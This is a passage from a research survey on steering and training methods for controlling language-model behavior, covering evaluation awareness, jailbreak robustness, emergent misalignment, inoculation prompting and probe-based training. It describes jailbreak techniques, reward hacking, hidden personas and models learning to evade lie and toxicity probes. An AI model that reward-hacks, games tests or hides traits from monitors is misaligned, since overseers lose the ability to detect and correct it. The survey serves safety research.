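A vector that reduces evaluation awareness may also weaken refusal directly. A November 2026 study by Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, measured the size of this effect in the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

They collected the model's written reasoning on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, and had another model mark sentences that referred to being tested. For each neuron, they computed

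d = (average activation in marked sentences − average elsewhere) / standard deviation

and ranked neurons by the size of d, whether positive or negative. Both averages came from the same pieces of reasoning, so differences in topic mattered less. Only 3 of the 147 marked sentences contained explicit refusals.

The intervention fixed each chosen neuron at its average activation outside the marked sentences. In QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses originally mentioned a test, depending on the model. Fixing 5,000 chosen neurons reduced this share to at most 1.4% without lowering general ability, while fixing random neurons had little effect. A probe for unstated awareness also gave lower readings, though it was only moderately good at telling test-like text from ordinary text.

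Refusals also fell, and Feng and colleagues considered three possible explanations: the model's reasoning no longer mentions a test, its unstated awareness of one is weaker, or the same neurons also promote refusal.

To test the last explanation, the researchers projected the refusal direction out of the change that the edit made to each layer's output. The corrected edit suppressed talk of tests about as well as the original edit and restored roughly half of the lost refusals. The neurons' direct push toward refusal therefore explained 48% to 57% of the drop in refusals, depending on how many neurons were edited. Missing mentions of a test explained at most 4% to 10%. Weaker unstated awareness of being tested could explain at most the remaining 39% to 47%, and other internal changes may account for some of that.

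A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. On questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the edit, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

If Claude's awareness vectors have a similar overlap, a rise in misbehavior after suppressing them would overstate how much good behavior depended on recognizing the test. The exact shares can't be applied to Claude because they come from one model and concern refusal, while the Claude audits covered many kinds of misbehavior. But auditors could apply the same correction to their own vectors.

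The study also compared the feature and concept levels. Steering QwQ-32B along an awareness direction only slightly reduced mentions of tests on AgentHarm. Fixing just 1,000 neurons reduced these mentions more and left refusals close to normal. Choosing the neurons on AgentHarm gave them an advantage there, but they also worked on other benchmarks.

### When a model's self-description changes but its behavior does not

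Mentioning a test and confessing a mistake are both kinds of self-report. An intervention that changes what a model reports about itself may not change what it does. In October 2026, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this by steering four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward or away from risk (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*).

The study measured behavior with two games in which the model chooses how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon. Going further earns more but risks losing the earnings. It measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks. The steering directions were built from four kinds of examples, and an effect counted only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations of the effects of random vectors.

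| Source of the direction | Median effect on behavior | Median effect on self-report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General personality descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Directions derived from descriptions made the models describe themselves as bolder or more cautious, but never had a clear effect on their choices. Directions derived from the models' own choices changed what they chose, with no clear effect on how they described themselves. Even then, a direction derived from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other.

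Only the directions from instructions changed both behavior and self-report, and they did so partly through superficial cues, such as choosing larger numbers. After the researchers removed the components for these cues, 32% of the effect on behavior remained. Among the other directions, those that changed behavior were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a behavior direction B with a self-report direction S, weighted by β:

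v = (1 − β)B + βS, or v = (1 − β)B − βS

Behavior and self-report moved together in 91% of cases with the plus sign, but in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases with the minus sign, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. The study covered one trait in fairly small models and measured single decisions, so longer tasks may give different results.

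Self-reports can still be useful evidence. Al Zami and colleagues tested their detector on data from a lie-detection competition, where the winner of one track had each suspect model judge its own transcript. But self-reports that help detect lies in an unmodified model may become unreliable after an intervention that changes them directly.

Researchers derived the honesty direction that did well on MASK from examples of a model reporting its own mistakes, and chose its settings by how honest those reports were. They did not measure whether it led the model to make fewer mistakes or stop trying to conceal them through its actions. If the developer of the heater model steers it toward honesty, asking it afterwards whether it misleads customers is a poor test. She needs to count how often it leaves out the recall, in conversations realistic enough that the model has little reason to treat them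 as tests.

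## Does control hold when the wording changes?

A customer worried about the heater's faults might ask whether the maker ever recalled it, whether it is safe to leave on overnight, or, in Spanish, whether a friend should buy one. A model trained to answer one of these questions honestly may mislead on another. Concept-level control should hold better across them because it acts on what a request means. If a model treats differently worded questions as the same, it presumably represents them similarly somewhere in the network.

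Averaging should help too. Suppose the activations for each example are the sum of a part c that reflects the concept and a part w that reflects the wording:

h = c + w

If a developer averages 100 examples with unrelated wordings, the w's mostly cancel, so their average is about a tenth as long as a typical w, while c stays the same. But if every honest example contains the same instruction and no misleading example does, the wording of that instruction doesn't cancel and becomes part of the direction.

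Control can therefore fail because a good direction stops working when users phrase their requests differently, or because the direction itself depends on how the developer phrased the examples. Goyal and Daumé use the term "robust specificity" for a somewhat different property, which concerns related behavior rather than the target.

Whether control holds also depends on the kind of edit. Projecting out a direction or suppressing a feature removes only what the request activated, so the edit may not work on a new wording that activates something else.

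### The same vector under changed prompts

*FaithSteer-BENCH*, a benchmark from March 2026, tests four ways of building a steering vector in six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. One is the difference of means, one uses a linear classifier, and two use the main direction along which activations vary. The researchers chose each steering strength in advance using separate questions and kept it fixed, as a developer would have to in a real product.

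Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the target behavior. The score is the average probability the model gives to that answer, so random guessing scores 0.5. The next table shows difference-of-means steering toward refusal. For the new role, the prompt presents the question as part of an evaluation by an AI governance body. The added rule is an instruction to follow a stated principle, such as always siding with humans. Base64 encodes ordinary text as an unreadable string of characters.

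| Model | Unsteered | Steered | New role | Added rule | Options 1/2 instead of A/B | Chinese | Base64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

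New roles and answer labels made little difference in most models. Translation into Chinese and the added rule each lowered three of the four scores. In Qwen, every change brought the score below that of the unsteered model on ordinary prompts, but steering had raised Qwen's score by only 0.04 before the changes.

Results for other behaviors were similar. Steering Gemma-7B against hallucination raised its score from 0.66 to 0.80. The score fell to 0.75 with a new role, 0.73 with an added rule and 0.49 in Base64.

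These figures are hard to interpret because the benchmark doesn't report how the unsteered models score on the changed prompts. The new role may have raised Llama-2-13B's score to 0.86 by making the model more cautious with or without the vector. Base64 caused the most consistent failures, but models of this size and age may be unable to read it. If so, they had to guess at the answers, and a refusal vector couldn't fix that.

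The benchmark's pass mark also favors vectors that never worked very well. To pass, a vector's score on every changed prompt must be at least 80% of its score on ordinary prompts. For refusal, only one of eight combinations of model and method passed, which was the difference of means in Gemma-7B. Its score fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, but that was still 83% of the 0.58 it started with. Llama-2-7B fell to 0.51 and failed because it had started at 0.77.

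Measurements inside the models give better evidence that steering depends on the prompt. The researchers recorded how the vector changed the activations on each prompt and compared that change with the average change. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean the vector had the same effect on every prompt. In the four cases they examined, the average similarity on ordinary prompts ranged from 0.26 to 0.75, so the vector's effect on the activations differed noticeably from prompt to prompt.

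However, this doesn't explain the failures on Base64. In Llama-2-13B, a vector from a linear classifier had a similarity of 0.60 on ordinary prompts and 0.91 on Base64 prompts, yet on the Base64 prompts its score dropped to about chance. A vector can evidently have a consistent internal effect without controlling the answer.

The multiple-choice format is another limitation, because giving more probability to one letter is much easier than writing a whole answer that shows the intended behavior. Raj found that vectors that reduced hallucination in two-choice questions didn't reduce it in full answers.

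### From English to other languages

SteerScope, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests full answers in several languages. The researchers built each intervention from English examples, kept the strength that worked best in English, and then gave the model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared the results with the unsteered model's results in the same language, which avoids the main problem with the scores above.

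Their measure of how much of the benefit survives is

retention = (average gain in the other four languages) / (gain in English)

The gain is in the combined score for concept expression, relevance and fluency. The next table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts. Each pair of figures gives the English result first, then the average for the other languages.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
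| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composed instruction | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |

In the other languages, prompting kept all of its net benefit and the difference of means kept less than half. The difference of means still produced the concept as strongly as in English, so the English examples had given it something that the model shares across languages, as the argument for concept-level control predicts. The net benefit of the difference of means fell because its damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled.

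One possible reason is that a small model writes less reliably in Korean than in English, so steering at the same strength disrupts it more. If so, a lower strength would do less damage but also produce less of the concept. A-PSR, which adjusts its strength to each token, kept as much of its benefit as LoRA did. Steering activations therefore doesn't always lead to poor retention, although it tended to retain less than prompting in both Gemma models that Yang and colleagues tested.

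### When users work against the instruction

Translation changes a request's wording, but users also reword requests to get around safeguards. In those cases, steering may be more reliable than a written instruction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* using SafeEdit, a dataset that wraps harmful requests in 48 types of jailbreak.

| Gemma-2-9B | Safe replies on SafeEdit | Grade-school math |
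| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| Handwritten instruction | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Automatically written instruction | 75.6% | 75.7% |
| Difference of means | 91.5% | 75.2% |
| Vector built from selected sparse features | 95.8% | 71.7% |

To check whether the instructions were just poorly written, the researchers recorded the model's activations with and without each instruction and used the difference as a steering vector. These vectors protected the model better than the written instructions did.

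Steering also increased the model's attention to the harmful part of the request and made that attention more consistent across attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that an instruction's influence can fade as it passes through the layers, while a vector acts directly at the layer where the developer adds it. A jailbreak also adds text that competes with the instruction for the model's attention, but it can't stop the developer from adding a vector.

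The main tests didn't include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so some of the improvement could come from over-refusal. That is a serious possibility, since the refusal directions Joad and colleagues tested increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

In August 2026, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tested whether the model's internal signal for refusal survives a change of context. Their method steers only when a gate opens. The gate compares the activations at the last token of the input with a refusal direction at every layer and averages the results:

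s = (cos(h₁, v₁) + cos(h₂, v₂) + … + cos(h_L, v_L)) / L

Here L is the number of layers, h is the activation at each layer and v is that layer's refusal direction. If s is above zero, the gate opens and steering starts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate opened for 93.0% of 200 harmful requests. It still opened for 89.5% when the researchers preceded each request with a harmless question on the same topic and the model's reply to it.

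The drop is small, but a single friendly exchange is a mild test. It measures whether the model's representation can still be read, which doesn't guarantee that steering along it still works. It also doesn't measure whether longer conversations make the gate open more often on harmless requests.

Models that reason in writing before they answer can also be harder to steer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that the written chain of thought in one model with 8 billion parameters can partly determine whether it refuses, and so weaken simple refusal steering.

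### Few tests at the feature level

Researchers have rarely tested single neurons or sparse features on reworded requests. The sparse-feature vector from Wang and colleagues comes closest, but it combines many features into one direction, so it is more like a concept direction. *FaithSteer-BENCH* includes no sparse-feature methods. SteerScope includes some, but its cross-language comparison omits them because their gains in English were too small.

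O'Brien and colleagues' multi-turn attacks, which succeeded somewhat more often against a clamped refusal feature than against a written instruction, are only indirect evidence.

Single features may well be more sensitive to wording than concept directions, because some fire on particular words. If a developer suppresses a feature that fires on "recall", the phrase "sent back to the factory" might activate a different one.

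### Does the direction depend on the examples?

Kwon and colleagues also tested how much the wording of their examples mattered. They wanted the model to refuse, explain the danger, and suggest a safe alternative. They built a vector for this by subtracting the average activations for bare refusals from those for explained refusals. They used written instructions to elicit both kinds of refusal, and tried three differently worded pairs of instructions.

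On 100 harmful requests, the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B both refused and offered an explanation or alternative 16% of the time. With the three vectors, it did so 92%, 91% and 80% of the time, so even the weakest worked far better than no steering. The rewording that scored 80% asked for much the same thing as the others, so wording alone may explain the 12-point gap between the best and worst results. But all three pairs contrasted the same two kinds of answer, so the test doesn't show what happens when a developer describes the concept differently or chooses other examples.

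The number of examples seems to matter less than one might expect. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, using a tenth of the original examples changed the refusal scores for difference-of-means steering by at most 0.03. Wang and colleagues raised the rate of safe replies in the base version of Gemma-2-9B from 62.3% to 74.6% with only four examples. But adding examples reduces only the effects of wording that vary between examples. If a thousand examples all shared a misleading cue, the vector would still contain it.

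The cue for honesty is often an instruction to be honest or to lie. The heater model's developer could vary those instructions, build a vector from each version and compare how the vectors steer the model. If their effects are very different, at least some of the vectors depend on more than honesty. Similar effects would be reassuring but not conclusive, because every vector might represent obeying an instruction rather than being honest without one.

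### Training a model to ignore the wording

A developer can also use consistency training, which trains the model to respond the same way across wordings. It allows a fairly direct comparison between training on outputs and training on activations. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only the question, and the wrapped prompt adds something that should not change the response, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer.

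At the output level, the original model answers the clean prompt, and training makes the same answer y more likely after the wrapped prompt:

loss = −log p(y | wrapped prompt)

At the activation level, training makes the activations on the wrapped prompt resemble the original model's activations on the clean one:

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h₀ comes from the model before training. The average covers every layer, but only the final tokens that both prompts share. This method tests the idea behind concept-level control, that similar internal representations should lead to similar behavior. It isn't strictly concept-level control, because it doesn't require finding a direction for sycophancy or refusal.

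Irpan and colleagues first tested that idea without training, by copying the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped prompt. When they copied activations at every layer and token of the prompt, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%. Most steering edits just one layer, which leaves the irrelevant text other ways to influence the answer.

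Output-level and activation-level training reduced sycophancy about equally well in Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but output-level training was better against jailbreaks. Activation-level training brought the activations on clean and wrapped prompts closer together, while output-level training moved them further apart. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to two wordings even as its internal representations of them become less similar.

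*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) repeated the comparison on five reasoning models and got a different result for jailbreaks. It paired about 100 harmful requests per model with rewrites that disguised the harm. In the table, "fixed" attacks are new rewrites prepared in advance, and "adaptive" attacks come from an attacker model that trained against each target and had 40 attempts at each request. Lower figures are better.

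| Successful attacks | Fixed: no training | Fixed: output level | Fixed: activation level | Adaptive: no training | Adaptive: output level | Adaptive: activation level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 0% | 5% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 18% | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63% | 51% | 2% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74% | 14% | 11% | 88% | 57% | 33% |
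| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% | 0% | 1% | 97% | 15% | 0% |

Output-level training was slightly better against fixed rewrites in two models, but activation-level training was better against the adaptive attacker in four of the five models and tied in the fifth. Adaptive attacks are the more informative safety test because real attackers also change their wording when an attempt fails.

Activation-level training gave more protection but lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output-level training. The main jailbreak tests didn't measure how often the trained models refused harmless requests that sound alarming.

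Shah and colleagues think the models' long written reasoning explains why their result differs from the earlier one. In output-level training, the model has to learn to imitate hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, whereas activation-level training acts on about six tokens just before the reasoning begins. To test this explanation, they replaced each trained model's reasoning with text that argued for complying. After activation-level training, all five models still refused at least 98% of the harmful requests. After output-level training, most of the models followed the inserted reasoning. The training sets were small, and more examples might have helped the output-level method.

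In Qwen3-8B, the average change made by activation-level training also worked as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks. The model refused almost no harmless prompts at moderate steering strength and about 21% of them at the highest. The same experiment worked only partly in three of the other models. So consistency training sometimes produces something like a refusal direction without being given one.

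Both kinds of training copy what the model already does on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes, citing another study, that this can make existing misalignment worse. If the heater model already omits the recall when a customer asks plainly about faults, consistency training would teach it to omit the recall however the customer asks.

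## Can acting on concepts shape what training teaches?

Consistency training copies what a model already does, but other training can give a model new faults. Suppose the heater company fine-tunes its model on transcripts from its best salespeople, some of whom hid recalls. The developer wants the model to learn how they sell, but the model may also learn to hide recalls, or to deceive people whenever deception is useful.

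### One set of examples, two lessons

The insecure-code experiments described earlier, which Betley and colleagues began in 2025, are the best-known case of a narrow fault becoming a broad one. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

A model could learn at least two lessons from the insecure programs in the training data. The narrow one is to write vulnerable code when someone asks for a program, and the broad one is to be an assistant that harms its users. Either lesson makes the example answers more probable, and supervised fine-tuning measures only that probability, so the example outputs don't determine which lesson the model learns.

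Training on subjects other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini, although a reward carries much less information than a written example.

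The training examples don't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### A persona inside GPT-4o

To find the broad lesson inside the model, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They then ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad data, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose.

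A feature that rises may accompany the bad behavior without causing it, so Wang and colleagues tested the top 1,000 by steering. They looked for features that made the original model misbehave when turned up and made the misaligned models behave better when turned down, while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. Ten features stood out. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, fired mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others concerned sarcasm or bad advice given as a joke.

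They suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. Strengthening a malicious character makes thousands of bad answers more likely at once, so fine-tuning on such answers tends to strengthen that character, which also makes its other habits more likely.

Turning up the toxic persona is a feature-level edit because it changes one entry in a dictionary, but that entry represents a whole character, the kind of target concept-level methods are meant for. The researchers found it without choosing the concept in advance, and they report making faster progress this way than with simpler representation engineering. The search was fairly easy, though, because they already knew what misbehavior to look for and the training had been short and narrow.

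The feature represents only part of misalignment. Turning it up made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas a sarcasm feature did reduce accuracy. The misalignment feature was still a useful warning sign, because its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment tests still showed 0%. Visible misalignment required 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

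Reversing the damage took little training. About 120 examples of secure code lowered the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to normal after several hundred examples.

Low scores on ordinary questions can also be misleading, as the insecure-code mixtures showed. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

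### Supplying the trait so that the weights need not learn it

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed one remedy in 2025 with persona vectors, which are difference-of-means directions for character traits such as sycophancy. An automated process builds each vector from a written description of the trait. In preventative steering, the developer applies the usual steering formula, h′ = h + αv, throughout fine-tuning, with the vector for the *unwanted* trait as v. She then removes it before releasing the model. Adding deception in order to prevent it sounds backwards, but a toy calculation shows why it can work. Suppose the sales transcripts fit best when the reading along a deception direction is 4 higher than normal. Let w be the part of that increase that comes from changes to the weights, and let the loss be

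(w + α − 4)²

Without steering, α is 0 and training ends at w = 4, so the finished model is more deceptive. With α = 4, the loss is zero at w = 0, so training doesn't change the weights along this direction, and the reading returns to normal once the developer removes the vector. With α = 6, training ends at w = −2, and the model becomes less deceptive than it was before training.

Something like that last case happened in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, where Chen and Arditi (2025) applied the method while training on ordinary medical answers that don't encourage sycophancy or hallucination. Both traits fell from their normal levels to about zero.

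The same work tested whether a model can learn new facts without becoming more likely to make things up. Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts that postdated its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its starting level and left accuracy at 79%. Steering the finished model until hallucination fell to the same level cut accuracy to 37%. It also damaged general knowledge, which preventative steering largely preserved.

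Tang, Murillo and colleagues (November 2026) found less favorable results in their audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on data full of hallucinations. The table compares no steering with the strongest setting they tried. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
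| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector left most of the hallucination in place but greatly reduced harmful answers. This may be partly because training on hallucinations had weakened refusal, and steering offset that damage. For sycophancy, the method suppressed more of the trait in Llama, but attack success rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge barely changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the shifts in refusal.

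Tang and colleagues ran each setting once. They also steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer in their follow-up, which could explain some of the weaker suppression.

### Taking the concept away

Casademunt and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025 with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). It removes the unwanted concept during training, so that the model has to fit the examples without using it. The update extends the projection formula to several directions:

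h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together represent the concept. The projection also applies when training works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. If g is the change in h′ that would reduce the loss, the layers below receive only g − QQᵀg, so the signal through that point doesn't train them to write more of the concept. The developer removes the projection after training.

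To find the directions that CAFT removes, researchers compare activations before and after a fine-tuning run that has gone wrong. They take either the main directions of change, which are dense, or the sparse features that changed. In both cases, a person or another model has to read the text that activates each one and decide which represent unwanted concepts.

### Naming the trait in the prompt

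Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations. Two groups introduced it in October 2025, Tan and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer keeps each example answer y but changes the prompt x into a prompt x′ that asks for the unwanted behavior. Training then minimizes

−log p(y | x′)

and users of the finished model see its response to x. The heater developer could put "mislead the customer if it helps the sale" above every transcript. Dishonest answers would then be what the prompt asked for, so the model would have less to learn about being dishonest without being asked.

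Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples were preceded by "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model usually answered in English and still often used capitals. A model trained on insecure code preceded by "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code but showed much less emergent misalignment. The meaning of the prompt mattered, because a similar prompt that described a coding assistant without mentioning the fault gave no protection.

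Wichers and colleagues trained a Qwen model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, apparently because it learned the syntax and format without the cheating. Prompts that brought out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training generally did more to keep the model from learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases they could measure. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. On a sycophancy task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

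By the definitions of the three levels, this is training on outputs combined with a prompt. It still acts on a concept, because the prompt names the concept and relies on the model's understanding of the words.

### How the methods compare

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods in nine setups with models from five families. Each training set combined a trait to keep, such as answering in French, with one to avoid, such as emergent misalignment. Three setups used traits that a prompt could not reliably bring out. In one of those, a safety-trained model refused to produce hate speech even when given an inoculation prompt to do so.

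| Method | What the developer needs in advance | Average balance of wanted and unwanted traits | Traits that prompts can't bring out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventative steering | A description of the trait and answers that show it | Among the best existing methods | Worked in two of three setups |
| CAFT | Directions for the trait and someone to interpret them | Worse | Slightly better than inoculation prompting |
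| Inoculation prompting | Wording that brings the trait out | Among the best existing methods | Among the weakest |

The differences between setups were large, so the averages don't show which method would suit a new problem. The CAFT implementation tested also found its directions differently from the original version, which may have affected its results.

Riché and colleagues then replaced the prompt with a set of weights called an inoculation adapter. They trained it to show the unwanted trait, froze it, and attached it while a separate adapter learned the task, then discarded the inoculation adapter. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly on average than either prompting or preventative steering, but it also preserved less of the wanted traits. A random adapter of the same size had no useful effect, so the protection came from training the adapter to show the trait.

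All of these methods require the developer to know which trait she is worried about. If the sales transcripts also encourage flattery and she inoculates them only against lying, the model may still learn to flatter customers.

### Inoculation prompting in practice

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models. According to Riché and colleagues, the company reported in 2025 that the method cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning.

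Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. Models trained without an inoculation prompt became broadly misaligned, while those trained with one scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in other models.

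They also tried to inoculate a model before the risky reinforcement learning began by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking, even in debates and when judging its own answers. After reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 per run compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The change in what the model said about reward hacking did not predict how later training would generalize. Similar documents did steer generalization when they created a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, but not when they had to override an existing one.

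Inoculation can also leave the trait in the model, tied to the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. That is a success if nobody uses the prompt again, but Dubiński and colleagues found that other prompts can also bring out the trait. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against a hidden Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona almost disappeared without a system prompt, but often came back when the prompt said "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With the original instruction, the model called itself Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models never inoculated.

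Those examples came from another source, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model writes itself. To get closer to that case, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers. Harmless or opposite prompts then caused no misalignment, but the exact inoculation prompt still caused 11.6% misalignment. The figure was 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a similar test.

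Wanted traits can become tied to the prompt too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* explains that if every good example carries the inoculation prompt, nothing in the data shows that the good behavior should appear without it. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that varying the prompt's wording during training reduces the problem. Inoculation adapters avoid some of this problem because the developer removes the adapter and users can't put it back. In three setups where prompting left such triggers, the researchers found none with the basic adapter.

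### Does training against a signal hide the trait?

A developer could also read a concept inside the model and penalize it directly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with sparse features that they had shown by steering to promote or reduce misalignment. For a feature that promotes it, the added penalty is the average over training tokens of

ReLU(f − f₀)²

where f is the feature's activation in the model during training and f₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning strengthens the feature. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times the sum of these penalties.

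Using features found from bad financial advice, the method reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data in Llama-3.1-8B. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. But the misalignment came back when training continued for much longer. Tests of the model's internals suggested that other features or layers had come to produce it instead.

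The main objection to training against internal signals is that it can stop a probe from detecting a trait without removing the trait. Suppose a probe measures deception as r·h. Training can lower the reading by making the model less deceptive, or by moving the representation of deception to a direction perpendicular to r, which leaves the model just as deceptive and the probe unable to detect it. CAFT may carry a similar risk, since the model could learn the trait along directions that Q leaves out. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting don't penalize an internal reading, so they don't directly reward hiding the trait from a probe.

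Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, summarize several studies in which models did learn to evade detectors. In one, by Gupta and Jenner, reinforcement learning defeated simple linear probes but not more robust designs. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* found both outcomes, depending on the training setup. The paper also describes a sensible answer, written by hand, that fooled the detector, which suggests that training could find such answers too.

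Wehner and Fritz got a more encouraging result in their own experiment, which used DPO to make Gemma-3-1B less toxic. They chose the preferred answer in each pair with either probes or an ordinary text classifier. After DPO, they trained new probes to see whether toxicity was still detectable.

| What chose the preferred answers | Toxic answers after training (23% before) | Detection by new probes (chance is 0.5) |
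| --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Training with probes left toxicity easier to detect than training with the text classifier did. The experiment used one small model and one training run per method, and the toxicity rates came from 100 prompts, so a three-point gap is a difference of only three answers.

How the probes are used in training probably matters. In this experiment the probes only ranked finished answers, so DPO never calculated how to change the activations to lower a probe's score. When Wehner and Fritz instead added the probe's score to the loss, which does allow that calculation, the probes used in training became slightly less accurate. New probes still detected toxicity well, but the method only reduced toxicity from 38% to 35%.

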